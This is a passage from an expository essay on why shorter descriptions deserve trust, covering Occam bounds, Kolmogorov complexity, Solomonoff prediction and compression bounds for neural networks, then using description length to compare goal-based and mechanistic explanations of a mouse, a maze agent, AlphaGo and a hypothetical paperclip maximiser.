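The cheese explanation beat the tailor-made list because its goal took 2 bits to name and the list took 100. This difference counts in its favour only if short descriptions deserve more trust than long ones. The arguments for trusting shorter descriptions support different conclusions, and some of them are not about length.

### Is the world simple?

The most direct argument is that simple hypotheses are more often true, but it is hard to see how anyone could know this about the world in general. In particular cases, we usually rely on other knowledge instead. For example, we expect a mouse to want cheese because we know what mice eat, not because that goal has a short description.

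The philosopher John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity generally stand in for background facts. According to Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), Norton thinks that ranking polynomials by degree helps only if the ranking matches the processes that produced the data. Sterkenburg also discusses a theorem by Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues, who compared a learning rule that penalises complex families with one that only minimises errors, and bounded how much data each needs to choose from the correct family. The penalising rule has the better bound if the truth lies in the simpler family and the worse bound if it lies in the complex one. The penalty would therefore be a good idea only for someone who already had reason to think the truth was simple.

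### Short descriptions are few

Another argument does not depend on that assumption. There are at most 2^*L* codewords of *L* bits, so only a few hypotheses can have short codewords, which makes it less likely that one of them fits the data by luck.

To make this exact, suppose we fix a list of goals and a prefix code for them before the first trial. Each goal *h* has a codeword of *L*(*h*) bits and predicts a move on every trial. Its observed error rate is the share of wrong predictions in *n* trials, and its true error rate is the probability of a wrong prediction on a new one. We assume that the trials are independent and come from the same source. For a single goal, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

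probability that the true rate exceeds the observed rate by *t* or more ≤ e^(−2*nt*²).

With many goals, some will look better than they are. We therefore choose a total failure probability *δ* and give each goal a share of it, *δ* × 2^−*L*(*h*), which is the method that *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) describes. Setting e^(−2*nt*²) equal to that share and solving for *t* gives

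*t*(*h*) = √[(*L*(*h*) ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*].

By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most *δ*. So with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every goal on the list satisfies

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + *t*(*h*).

The cheese goal has a 2-bit codeword, so with 100 trials and *δ* = 0.05, the margin *t* is 0.15. Its observed error rate was 0.20, so the bound on its true error rate is 0.35, which is better than guessing. For a goal with a 100-bit codeword, the margin is 0.60. Even if such a goal fits every observed move, the bound doesn't rule out that it predicts worse than a coin flip.

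The calculation is simpler for perfect fits. If a million goals, each about 20 bits long, predict no better than a coin flip, the probability that at least one matches all 100 moves is below 2^−80. With 2^100 such goals, a match would not be surprising. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this an Occam principle, meaning that a hypothesis much shorter in bits than the number of observations is unlikely to encode arbitrary labels.

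But the derivation uses only the codeword lengths, and we can assign the short codewords to any goals we like. If our four candidates had been four sealed lists of 100 moves each, the margin for each would still have been 0.15. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, traces this point to Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that the number of hypotheses matters, not their nature. Daniel Herrmann later illustrated it with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from a small set of deliberately complicated hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee. So the argument supports committing to few hypotheses in advance, but it doesn't show that they should be simple.

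We can still choose bad codewords. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that weights tighten the bound when they match the source of the data and may loosen it when they don't. With the hostile analyst's 30-bit codeword, the bound for the cheese after 100 trials would have been 0.54, which is too loose to be useful.

The 95% is the probability, before the first trial, that all the bounds will hold for the resulting record. It is not the probability that the cheese explanation is true given the 80 hits; calculating that would require a prior.

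### A strategy for prediction

Grünwald treats the minimum description length principle as a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false, rather than as a claim about how simple the world is. He again uses the example of fitting polynomials to an exponential curve, which no polynomial matches exactly. With little data, a second-degree polynomial still predicts better than the polynomial that fits best when the degree is unrestricted. As data accumulate, the principle selects higher degrees, and the selected curves approach the exponential.

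Overfitting is also harder to notice than underfitting. When a family of curves is too simple, its best member usually fits the old data about as badly as it predicts new data, so we can see from the old data that something is wrong. An overfitted curve fits the old data very well, so we notice the problem only when new data arrive.

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave a related argument based on the Akaike information criterion (AIC). They took the aim of curve fitting to be predictive accuracy. The best-fitting curve in a family fits the existing data better, on average, than it will predict new data, and AIC corrects for this with a penalty that grows with the number of adjustable parameters. On their account, simplicity matters because of this correction, whether or not nature is simple.

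They also raised a difficulty for their own argument, known as the subfamily problem. After seeing the data, we can pick a very complicated curve that passes through every point and consider the family that contains only that curve. This family has no adjustable parameters and fits perfectly, so it gets the best possible score, just as the mouse's list got an AIC of 0. Sterkenburg replies that guarantees of this kind hold before sampling and for families chosen before sampling. Nobody could have known in advance that this curve would fit, so no guarantee covers choosing it. The reply seems right to methodologists who accept such guarantees, but it again makes the justification depend on when we chose the family.

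Sterkenburg's own defence of the penalty is a means-ends argument. If we want to use a very flexible collection of hypotheses and still have a guarantee about prediction, we must divide it into smaller families beforehand and trade each family's fit against its penalty. He measures a family's flexibility by its capacity, the largest number of cases for which it has a matching hypothesis for each possible yes-or-no labelling. Capacity doesn't depend on how we write the hypotheses down, and it can differ greatly from the number of parameters. The family of sine curves sin *αx* has one parameter but unlimited capacity, because there are sets of cases of any size for which each possible labelling is matched by some *α*.

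Sterkenburg argues for accepting the penalty even though the truth may not be in one of the small families, because we gain a lot if it is and lose little if it isn't. In one of his examples, 100 nested families have capacities from 1 to 100. With the penalty, the error margin for the 25th family is about half what it would be if we searched the largest family without a penalty. For the 100th family, it is only slightly wider.

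In the simpler case of the mouse, we can use one bit to mark whether the record uses one of my four goals or some other list of moves. The record then takes 78.5 bits if we use the cheese and 101 if we have to write out the list. Without the four goals, it would always take 100 bits, so including them saves 21.5 bits if we can use the cheese and adds one bit if we have to write out the list.

If we are unlucky, we will probably also notice, since the chosen goal will fit badly or the method will fall back on the long lists. This is a good reason to have some order of preference among hypotheses, but a weaker reason to prefer any particular order, because four other goals would have carried the same risk of one bit. Sterkenburg accepts this and attaches simplicity to families of hypotheses rather than single ones. His argument therefore gives no support to a single goal attribution merely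 for being short.

### The shortest program

We might avoid choosing a list of goals by using a code that covers every hypothesis a computer can express. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints the object and stops. We write *K*A(*x*) for the complexity of *x* in language A.

It might seem that this depends entirely on the language. But if A and B are both general-purpose languages, we can write an interpreter in A, a program that runs any program written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for *x* gives an A program for *x*, so

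*K*A(*x*) ≤ *K*B(*x*) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. The invariance theorem therefore states that the two complexities differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on *x*.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object. We could try running every program shorter than the best one found so far, but some may run for ever, and there is no general way to tell which. The length of any program that prints *x* is an upper limit on the complexity of *x*, but we may never know whether a shorter program exists.

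Ray Solomonoff used the same idea for prediction in 1964. Suppose we feed a general-purpose computer with random bits from a fair coin. A particular program of *l* bits comes up with probability 2^−*l*. *Algorithmic Information Theory* defines Solomonoff's prior *M*(*x*) as the probability that the output starts with *x*:

*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^−*l*(*p*) over the programs *p* whose output starts with *x*.

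The sum includes only the shortest version of each program, so that the same program isn't counted again with useless bits added at the end. Sequences that short programs can produce get high probabilities, and all the programs that fit the data so far contribute to the prediction.

We can also write this prior as a weighted mixture of predictors, with a positive weight *w* for every predictor that a computer can run. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves that it predicts well by the argument we used for the mixture of error rates. If a predictor gives the data probability *P*, the mixture gives them at least *w* × *P*, so

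mixture's code length ≤ predictor's code length − log2 *w*.

The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log2 *w* bits, where *w* is the predictor's weight, on every sequence, however long. If the predictor "hits with probability 0.8" has a weight of 2^−50, the mixture loses at most 50 bits more than that predictor over a million trials. Over 100 trials, though, the predictor saves fewer than 50 bits compared with chance.

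Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the result that makes Solomonoff's prior look like a general justification of Occam's razor. The proof requires only that every predictor has a positive weight. If we shifted weight to some long programs, the bound would still hold with the new values of *w*.

No one can use the prior itself either, because no computer can calculate it. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 why this is unavoidable. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. Practical versions therefore have to be approximations, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that different computable approximations don't always converge on the same predictions.

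The prior might still describe the world if natural processes resemble computers running random programs. However, *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports that many simple outputs are rare in some systems that turn random inputs into outputs. A simpler hypothesis is still often more probable in such systems, but the exceptions are common enough to weaken the argument for preferring it.

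### A language with a word for the list

The main objection is that we are free to choose the language. Given an ordinary programming language A, we can define a new language B whose definition contains the mouse's record. In B, the one-symbol program 1 means "the goal is to make these 100 moves", and a program that starts with 0 means whatever the rest of it means in A.

B is still a general-purpose language, since it can express everything that A can, using one extra bit. If the cheese took 2 bits in A, it takes 3 in B, and the cheese explanation takes 78.5 bits in total. The tailor-made list takes 1 bit and leaves nothing else to encode, so its total is 77.5 bits shorter.

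This doesn't contradict the invariance theorem, because an interpreter for B has to contain the list, so the constant is about 100 bits or more. For a record of a million moves, it would be about a million bits. The theorem applies to every possible sequence once two languages are fixed. In the objection, the language is chosen after the sequence, and Sterkenburg notes that the difference in complexity can then be anything. The same freedom exists when one language is built for describing goals and another for describing mechanisms.

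One reply is that, as with any code, we must fix the language before we see the data, and B was written afterwards. Sterkenburg quotes the computer scientists Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, who similarly conclude that hypotheses don't inherently differ in how well they generalise, and that what matters is choosing the language independently of the sample.

This reply works against languages built to fit the data, but it doesn't help when two people honestly chose different languages beforehand and there are too few data to outweigh the difference. It is also hard to apply to behaviour that everyone has already seen, since we can then only ask whether a language would have seemed natural to someone who hadn't seen it.

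The other reply is to collect more data. The special symbol in B covers only the first 100 trials. To keep fitting perfectly after that, the list needs about one more bit per move, whereas the cheese explanation needs about 0.72 if the mouse keeps its hit rate of 80%. The cheese explanation therefore becomes as short as the list after about 380 trials in total. If we had given the cheese a codeword of 1,000 bits, the cheese explanation would have needed about 3,600 trials to beat chance.

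More data can't help if nobody can obtain them, or if the critic may define a new language after each batch. They also can't help when two goals predict the same behaviour in every situation we observe, because both code lengths then grow at the same rate and the initial difference remains. Grünwald concedes that the invariance theorem guarantees little for small samples, where the chosen hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. He recommends less expressive codes designed for the problem, together with parametric complexity. This fixes the code length for the mouse's error rate to within a bit or so, but we still have to decide which goals to list.

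### When every explanation is false

Our list of goals rarely contains the exact truth; mice get tired, for example, and none of our explanations includes fatigue. The Occam bound holds even when every goal on the list is false, if the trials are independent and come from the same source. Choosing by code length is less safe, because code length depends on the probabilities a hypothesis assigns as well as on how often its predictions are right.

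Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2004 that this can go wrong however much data is available. In the classification problem they constructed, standard Bayesian and minimum description length methods never approach the error rate of the best classifier on an infinite list. The hypotheses assume that errors are equally likely on all cases, but some cases are easy and others hard. A mouse that never misses in good light and guesses in the dark would violate the same assumption in our cheese explanation, though this alone need not cause the failure. By contrast, choosing the goal with the smallest sum of observed error rate and *t*(*h*) would eventually do almost as well as choosing the best goal, since the margin for any fixed goal shrinks to zero.

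In 2017 Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found a similar failure in simulations of ordinary linear regression. The model assumed that the random error had the same spread everywhere, but in the data the spread varied. As the sample grew, Bayesian inference put its weight on worse models with more and more parameters.

This happens because a mixture can predict much better than the hypotheses in it. Suppose a mouse moves at random, and one hypothesis gives a hit probability of 0.9 while another gives 0.1. Each needs an average of 1.74 bits per trial, but their equally weighted average gives a probability of 0.5 and needs only 1 bit. With just two hypotheses, the weights soon become unequal, but with enough bad hypotheses the mixture can keep benefiting from averaging. Its code is then short even though every heavily weighted hypothesis predicts poorly.

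This matters for goal attribution because we usually want to name one goal, and a mixture of goals can predict well even if no single goal in it does. Grünwald and van Ommen address the problem by raising the probability of the data to a power below 1, which they learn from the data. This gives each bit of fit less weight, so complexity matters more in the comparison.

### Networks with more parameters than data

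Large neural networks seem to contradict the advice to penalise complexity. Many have far more parameters than training examples and fit those examples perfectly, yet they predict new ones well. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers could also fit training images that had been given random labels. The networks could therefore have fitted almost any labels, so by the earlier reasoning about flexibility, their fit to the real ones should have been little evidence that they would predict new examples well.

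Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that we should measure a trained network by the probability that a prior fixed before training gives it, rather than by its number of parameters. We can get such a prior from the compressed size of the network's file. The bound is then the same as for the mouse's goals, with this size as *L*(*h*).

Suppose a network has a million parameters and is trained on 50,000 images. If we store each parameter in 32 bits, the margin is about 15, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the trained network compresses to 1,000 bytes, the margin is 0.24. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed this far. With ten categories, the labels alone contain about 166,000 bits of information, so the margin is above 1. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore differ in whether they have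 a useful guarantee.

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) developed bounds on this basis, with a prior that falls as Kolmogorov complexity rises. That complexity can't be calculated, so the paper uses the compressed size as an upper limit on it. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) extends the method to language models. Because words in a text are not independent of each other, it replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a bound for sequences. The usual recipe for such models is about 20 training tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so they are not overparameterised in the way many image classifiers are.

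These bounds explain why a compressible network predicts well, but not why training finds compressible networks. Mingard and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), propose that networks are already biased towards simple functions before training. They randomly chose the parameters of untrained networks that compute yes-or-no functions. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often than complicated ones. A function's probability was roughly proportional to 2^(−L), where L is its length under a standard compression method. The paper compares this bias with Solomonoff's prior.

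Sterkenburg finds the observation interesting but thinks the comparison adds nothing, because every predictor corresponds to some code and so favours whatever is short in that code. Finding that a network's preferences match a popular compression method is a starting point, but we still need to know which kinds of data those preferences suit, and we can't learn this from Solomonoff's theory. He also leaves open how far his defence of penalties applies to networks that learn well without an explicit penalty.

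A compressed file of this kind is a short description of what a network does, but it need not mention a goal. The same is true of a short program that moves a mouse towards the smell of cheese.

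## Goal or mechanism: comparing two descriptions of one system

A program that moves a mouse towards the smell of cheese predicts the same moves as the goal of getting the cheese. If we allow for errors in the same way, the moves take 75.5 bits to encode under either description, so we can't choose between them by fit. We have compared goals with chance and with other goals, but a mechanism is a different kind of alternative. It maps a system's observations directly to its actions, without mentioning a goal.

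### Stances and real patterns

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. With the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what the system is made of. With the design stance, we assume that it works as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. With the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings and experience, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

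The intentional stance works on people almost all the time, and Dennett also applies it to chess computers, clams and even lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to take the best route to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. In Dennett's view, any system that the stance predicts reliably and in quantity really does have beliefs. A sceptic could answer that an observer can see purposes almost anywhere, so we need a way to tell when the pattern is in the behaviour itself.

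Dennett (1991) proposes in *Real Patterns* that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing them item by item, whether or not anybody has found it. His example is a picture of alternating black and white bars, made of 900 dots, some of which have been changed by random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. We can instead describe the bars and list the exceptions. If a quarter of the dots have the wrong colour, specifying them takes about 735 bits, so the bars are a real pattern as long as we can describe them in fewer than 165 bits. If half of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions saves nothing.

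By this criterion, the mouse's preference for cheese is a real pattern because it shortens the description of the 100 moves to 77.5 bits, but the tailor-made list is not a real pattern. Dennett similarly notes that sending only a picture's name saves nothing, because a system with a name for every possible picture needs names of up to 900 bits.

The same data can contain more than one real pattern. One observer may use a simple pattern and accept many errors, while another finds some order in those errors and uses a more complicated pattern that makes fewer. Both will make money by betting on the next item at suitable odds. We could usually use total code length to decide which pattern is better, but Dennett thinks the choice also depends on how quickly we can apply each one and how serious an error would be. He adds that two interpretations of one person's beliefs and desires could both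 predict well in the long run and still give different predictions about crucial decisions, and that no deeper fact would make either one right.

The speed of prediction matters most in his example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one fixed rule about their neighbours. In principle, somebody could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. Anyone who knew the starting state could predict everything perfectly from the rule, but finding the next chess move would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who treats the configuration as a chess player can work out a likely move in their head. The rule takes only a few sentences to state, so much of what the intentional stance saves here is calculation, which code length doesn't measure.

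### Bennett's test

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that explaining behaviour by a goal must do more than make prediction convenient. His "unity condition" allows us to explain a set of behaviour by a goal only if no single mechanism covers the same cases. Chemical explanations of an animal's movements go deeper and are more precise than explanations in terms of wants, so we need a reason for not always preferring them. Bennett's reason is that a goal can group cases that have nothing else in common. An animal may get food by running, digging, swimming or keeping still, in response to many kinds of sight, smell and sound. In each case, the animal had evidence that some movement would bring it food, and it made that movement.

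An animal that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical fails the test, because one kind of stimulus always leads to one kind of movement. A chameleon catching flies would fail too if a simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement controlled every catch. An animal fails if such a mechanism exists, even if nobody has discovered it. Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree, so a goal that covers thousands of different mechanisms is fully legitimate, and one that covers a handful is only passable.

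He uses the same approach to choose between goals. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry when a leopard is near. It may want the other monkeys to climb trees or to believe that there is a leopard. If it also calls when the others are already in trees, "it wants them to climb" no longer covers every case, but "it wants them to be in a tree" does. To credit the monkey with a wish about beliefs, we would need cases that no goal about movements could cover.

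By this test, we shouldn't attribute a goal to the mouse in the corridor if it always follows the smell, because one kind of stimulus then leads to one kind of movement on every trial. The same mouse might pass if we also saw it climb, dig and gnaw its way to cheese it had located by sight or from memory.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a goal will predict anything new. Bennett imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty of the cities he knows, each for a different reason, and these turn out to be exactly the ones whose governments have a ward system. If this is a coincidence, it gives us no reason to expect Joe to hate the next city he encounters that has a ward system. But we would rarely have grounds to believe in such a coincidence. If Joe knew 100 cities, 40 of them with ward systems, and hated 40 at random, the probability that he would hate exactly those with ward systems would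 be about 2^−93.

According to Bennett, natural selection gives us a reason to expect the pattern to continue in animals, since it preserves mechanisms because they help the animal get food. Learning from experience gives us another reason. In both cases, once we have seen some of an animal's ways of getting food, we can reasonably expect it to have others.

### A stone, a thermostat and a Go-playing network

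We can try these tests on three examples from Orseau and colleagues, starting with a falling stone. Saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. Newton's laws predict the whole path, so adding the goal makes the description longer without improving it. The laws also cover every falling stone with a single mechanism, so the goal also fails Bennett's test.

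For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally long. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is a mechanism, and "keep the temperature close to the setting" is a goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore treat it as a borderline case. Dennett is willing to say that the thermostat turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. Bennett rejects the goal because a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70 explains everything that "it wants the room at 68" explains, and he prefers the mechanism when both explain the same behaviour. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, writes that Dennett often seems to rely on something like the unity condition, and suggests that adopting it openly would have kept him from attributing beliefs to thermostats.

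The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network chooses a move directly from the position and plays well even without searching ahead. Its description as a mechanism is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its description by a goal, "it wants to win at Go", is only a few words long.

By Dennett's criterion, this goal describes a real pattern if it helps us predict the moves. Suppose a position offers 200 legal moves, so naming one takes 7.6 bits. If a strong player could guess the network's move half of the time, specifying the move to that player would take only about 4.8 bits on average. Over many moves, the bits saved would easily exceed the bits needed to state the goal.

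The network seems to pass Bennett's test, though the test is harder to apply because every input is a board position and every output is a move, which sounds like one kind of stimulus and one kind of response. Bennett counts cases as one kind only if they differ in a small number of parameters, and Go positions can differ at hundreds of points. The network's choices are united by their tendency to lead to wins. One set of numbers produces every move, but Bennett allows different mechanisms to share most of their physical parts.

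The goal of winning has a short description partly because it leaves out how to win. Only someone who can already play Go well could use it to predict the next move, and anyone making a full comparison with the mechanism has to decide whether to include that skill in the length of the goal description.

### Turning the comparison into a probability

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. They define a device as a rule that gives the probability of each output after each history, with no goal in it. They choose a set of devices, give each a prior weight, and average their predictions:

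*M*device = the sum, over devices *d*, of *w*(*d*) × *P*(outputs | inputs, *d*).

They do the same for agents with different goals:

*M*agent = the sum, over goals *u*, of *w*(*u*) × *P*(outputs | inputs, *u*).

Each sum is a Bayesian mixture, so −log2 of it is a code length for the system's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability. Bayes' rule then yields

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*agent / (*M*agent + *M*device).

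If the agent mixture needs 10 fewer bits than the device mixture, the odds that the system is an agent are 2^10, or about a thousand to one.

A goal gives no probabilities until we say how the agent pursues it. Orseau and colleagues use a model of the environment to work out which actions are best for the goal after each history. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − *ε* and some other action with probability *ε*. If several actions tie for best, each gets an equal share of 1 − *ε*, and the remaining actions share *ε* equally. The calculation weights all values of *ε* equally, as we did for the mouse. If the agent took a best action on *H* of *T* steps, its behaviour gets the probability

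(the product of the shares) / ((*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *H*)).

Here the actions at each step are split into two groups, the best ones and the rest, and the share for a step is 1 divided by the number of actions in the chosen action's group. The mouse has one best action and one other, so all its shares are 1 and the formula gives 75.5 bits, as before.

### Six paths through a maze

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated maze with four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenter steers a triangle through the maze, one cell at a time, and the program calculates whether the triangle's path looks more like an agent's or a device's.

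A device in this experiment reacts to two things, the contents of the cell in front of it and its own last move. The cell can be empty or contain a wall or one of the four balloons, and the last move can have been in any of four directions, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. There are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, ways to assign one move to each context, so naming a particular assignment would take 48 bits. The device mixture usually needs far fewer because it learns the assignment from the path. Its formula is equivalent to predicting each move with probability

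(times the system has made this move in this context + 1) / (visits to this context + 4).

The first move in a new context takes 2 bits, repeated moves take fewer and fewer, and contexts that never come up cost nothing.

The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 everywhere else, and the program works out the best moves from a full map of the maze. The paper reports code lengths in natural units, which are converted to bits in the table. The table omits the code lengths for the wall-following path because the published figures are inconsistent.

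| Path | Device, bits | Agent, bits | Favoured description and its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device, 1.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent, 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a detour | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent, 1.00 |
| Follows the walls | – | – | Device, 1.00 |
| Changes goal on the way | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent, 1.00 |
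| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device, 0.92 |

Running in circles is easy to describe as a reaction. If the triangle keeps passing through the same four contexts, the formula above gives about 26 bits for 25 steps, which agrees with the published result. Using the four goals doesn't shorten the description below the 50 bits needed to choose each of the 25 moves at random.

The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the fastest route takes 36. Despite this detour, describing the triangle as an agent seeking the balloon saves 28 bits compared with chance, because the balloon is hard to reach by reacting only to the cell ahead.

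Orseau and colleagues observe that the triangle following the wall seems less like an agent once we know the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The experiment shows only that this rule predicts the path better than the assumption that the triangle wants a balloon. It doesn't compare the rule with a desire to avoid walls, which might also seem to explain the path, because that was not among the four goals.

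On the fifth path, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards the green one before reaching the first. Describing this path with a single fixed goal would take 132.9 bits, so the device description would be shorter. The 43.7 bits in the table come from a mixture that lets the goal change with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. Each change adds about log2(*t* + 1) bits for its timing and, with four goals, 2 bits for naming the new one. At step 20 this comes to 6.4 bits, which is worthwhile if the new goal then predicts a long stretch of moves. Explaining every odd move by a new goal would soon take more bits than describing the moves as chance.

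The result for random movement is misleading on its own. It gives "device" a 92% probability, but a uniformly random choice among four moves needs only 200 bits for 100 steps, fewer than either mixture. The method divides all the probability between devices and agents, so "device" gets a high probability only because it fits the movement less badly than "agent" does. If we added "moves at random" as a third possibility with an equal prior, its posterior probability would be about 95%. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose avoids this problem by comparing a goal directly with chance.

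### The price of a planner

Agents and devices are easy to tell apart in the maze because the devices there cannot plan ahead and the goals refer only to balloons. In a general-purpose programming language, either kind of description can be converted into the other by adding a fixed amount of code.

Orseau and colleagues also consider the set of all devices that a computer can run, weighted by Solomonoff's prior. Some of these devices consist of a planner, which works out the best actions for any goal, followed by a goal. If the planner takes *c* bits, every goal of *ℓ* bits has a device of *ℓ* + *c* bits that makes the same predictions. The best goal can therefore give a description of the behaviour at most *c* bits shorter than the best device gives, however long we watch.

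We can go the other way with a tailor-made goal, which rewards doing what a given device would do, provided that the device always picks a definite action. If the instructions for the reward take *k* bits in addition to the device's own program, a device of *ℓ* bits has a matching goal of *ℓ* + *k* bits. Together the two constructions give

−*k* ≤ (bits for the best device) − (bits for the best goal) ≤ *c*.

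This is an instance of the invariance theorem, with one language for mechanisms and another for goals. How much the limit matters depends on *c*, which varies with the programming language. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can reach 2^1000 to one, so the limit may not matter much in practice. In a language with a built-in planner, *c* might be only 3 bits, and the probability that a system is an agent could then never exceed 8/9, whatever the system did.

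### Charging for calculation

One fix is to penalise running time as well as length. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, gives less weight to programs that take longer to produce their output. In a simple version, a program of *ℓ* bits that runs for *t* steps has weight 2^(−*ℓ*)/*t*. Its penalty is therefore *ℓ* + log2 *t* bits, and each doubling of the running time adds one bit.

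A device that contains a planner now incurs a penalty for running it. Suppose the planner finds the best moves by trying every sequence of 20 moves in four directions. There are 4^20, or 2^40, such sequences, so the search adds at least 40 bits to the device's penalty. Orseau and colleagues do not penalise the agent description for the same search. The advantage of a goal is therefore no longer limited to *c* bits and can grow with the difficulty of the planning problem.

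The repair creates a new problem with tailor-made goals. Suppose a device's program takes 100 bits and runs for 2^40 steps, which brings its total to 140 bits. If *k* is 20, the tailor-made goal for this device totals only 120 bits, because the agent's calculation adds no bits. The goal therefore has the lower total, and nearly everything starts to look like an agent.

To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for a goal's length, by giving the goal a weight of 2^−2*ℓ* instead of 2^−*ℓ*. The tailor-made goal then takes 240 bits, and the device becomes the better description.

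The factor of 2 has no deeper justification, and it also penalises genuine goals. Suppose a planner takes 1,000 bits and running it adds 40. An agent with a goal of *ℓ* bits then counts as 2*ℓ* bits, and the device that combines the planner with the same goal counts as *ℓ* + 1,040. The rule favours the agent description by 940 bits for a goal of 100 bits, but it favours the device description for any goal longer than 1,040 bits, even if the system really does work by planning. Using the rule thus means assuming that real goals are simple, which may be wrong for people and other systems that want many things at once.

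### Constant rewards and systematic mistakes

A constant reward makes every action optimal, and the formula divides probability equally among actions that tie for best, so a constant reward predicts no better than chance. This answers the objection, raised by some readers, that such a reward would fit any behaviour perfectly and always come out as the best goal. For the mouse, a constant reward takes 100 bits to describe the moves and another 6.7 because the formula still averages over error rates, even though no action is wrong. The total of 106.7 bits is more than either the cheese explanation or pure chance takes. A reward that is constant except for a penalty in one rarely reached state does little better, because the actions still tie almost everywhere else.

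A more serious problem is that the experimenters chose the four goals by hand. The method can compare listed goals, but it gives no practical way to search for the right list. In the maze, the balloons are obviously the likely targets, but we may have much less idea of what to list for an unfamiliar system.

The agent model also fits real mistakes poorly. An average chess player facing a grandmaster is clearly trying to win, despite having almost no chance. In the model, every move except the best is equally likely, so giving away the queen is as probable as playing the second-best move. Real players make mistakes for reasons, such as overlooking a threat, and someone who knew what they had overlooked could often predict the mistake.

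Dennett's strategy includes an agent's beliefs for this reason. The general framework of Orseau and colleagues also allows an agent to learn and to have an imperfect model of its environment, but their experiment gives the agent a perfect map. The devices they compare with agents are closer to Dennett's design stance than to the physical stance they set out to formalise. For example, "When there is a wall in front, turn right" describes how something works without mentioning what it is made of.

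### The telos margin

Several proposals on AI safety forums measure how goal-directed a system is by how much a goal shortens its description. The comment on Shah's argument contains one such proposal, and *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* develops another in more detail. It starts from the saying that people are "adaptation executors" rather than utility maximisers, meaning that they carry out a collection of habits that evolution happened to produce. A tailor-made utility function fits those habits too, so the difference between an executor and a maximiser has to lie in which description is simpler.

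The proposal compares two lengths:

- The behaviour complexity is the length of the shortest program that turns the system's history into its next action.
- The utility complexity is the length of the shortest utility function for which the behaviour is optimal, plus the bits needed to pick out this behaviour from all the others that are optimal for the same function.

The utility complexity includes extra bits to specify which behaviour we mean, so a constant reward doesn't count as a simple explanation. A constant reward is very short to state, but every behaviour is optimal under it, so picking out one behaviour adds nearly the whole behaviour complexity. The method of Orseau and colleagues achieves the same effect by splitting probability among tied actions.

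A tailor-made utility function exceeds the behaviour complexity by at most some constant *k*. The telos margin (from the Greek word for purpose) is the amount by which the best utility function improves on this:

telos margin = behaviour complexity + *k* − utility complexity.

According to *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a pocket calculator has almost no margin, because the goal "give the right answer" is as complex as the behaviour it describes. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips would have an enormous margin, because its goal is simple but it responds suitably to every obstacle. People would fall in between. According to the post, the margin has no upper limit, because a simple goal can produce arbitrarily complex behaviour.

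The planner bound contradicts this claim. If a planner takes *c* bits, we can write a program for the paperclip machine by combining the planner with the paperclip goal. The behaviour complexity is then at most the utility complexity plus *c*, so

telos margin ≤ *k* + *c*.

With a 1,000-bit planner and a *k* of 100, no system's margin could exceed 1,100 bits. The paperclip machine's behaviour may be elaborate and still have a short description, just as a short program can print a billion digits of π.

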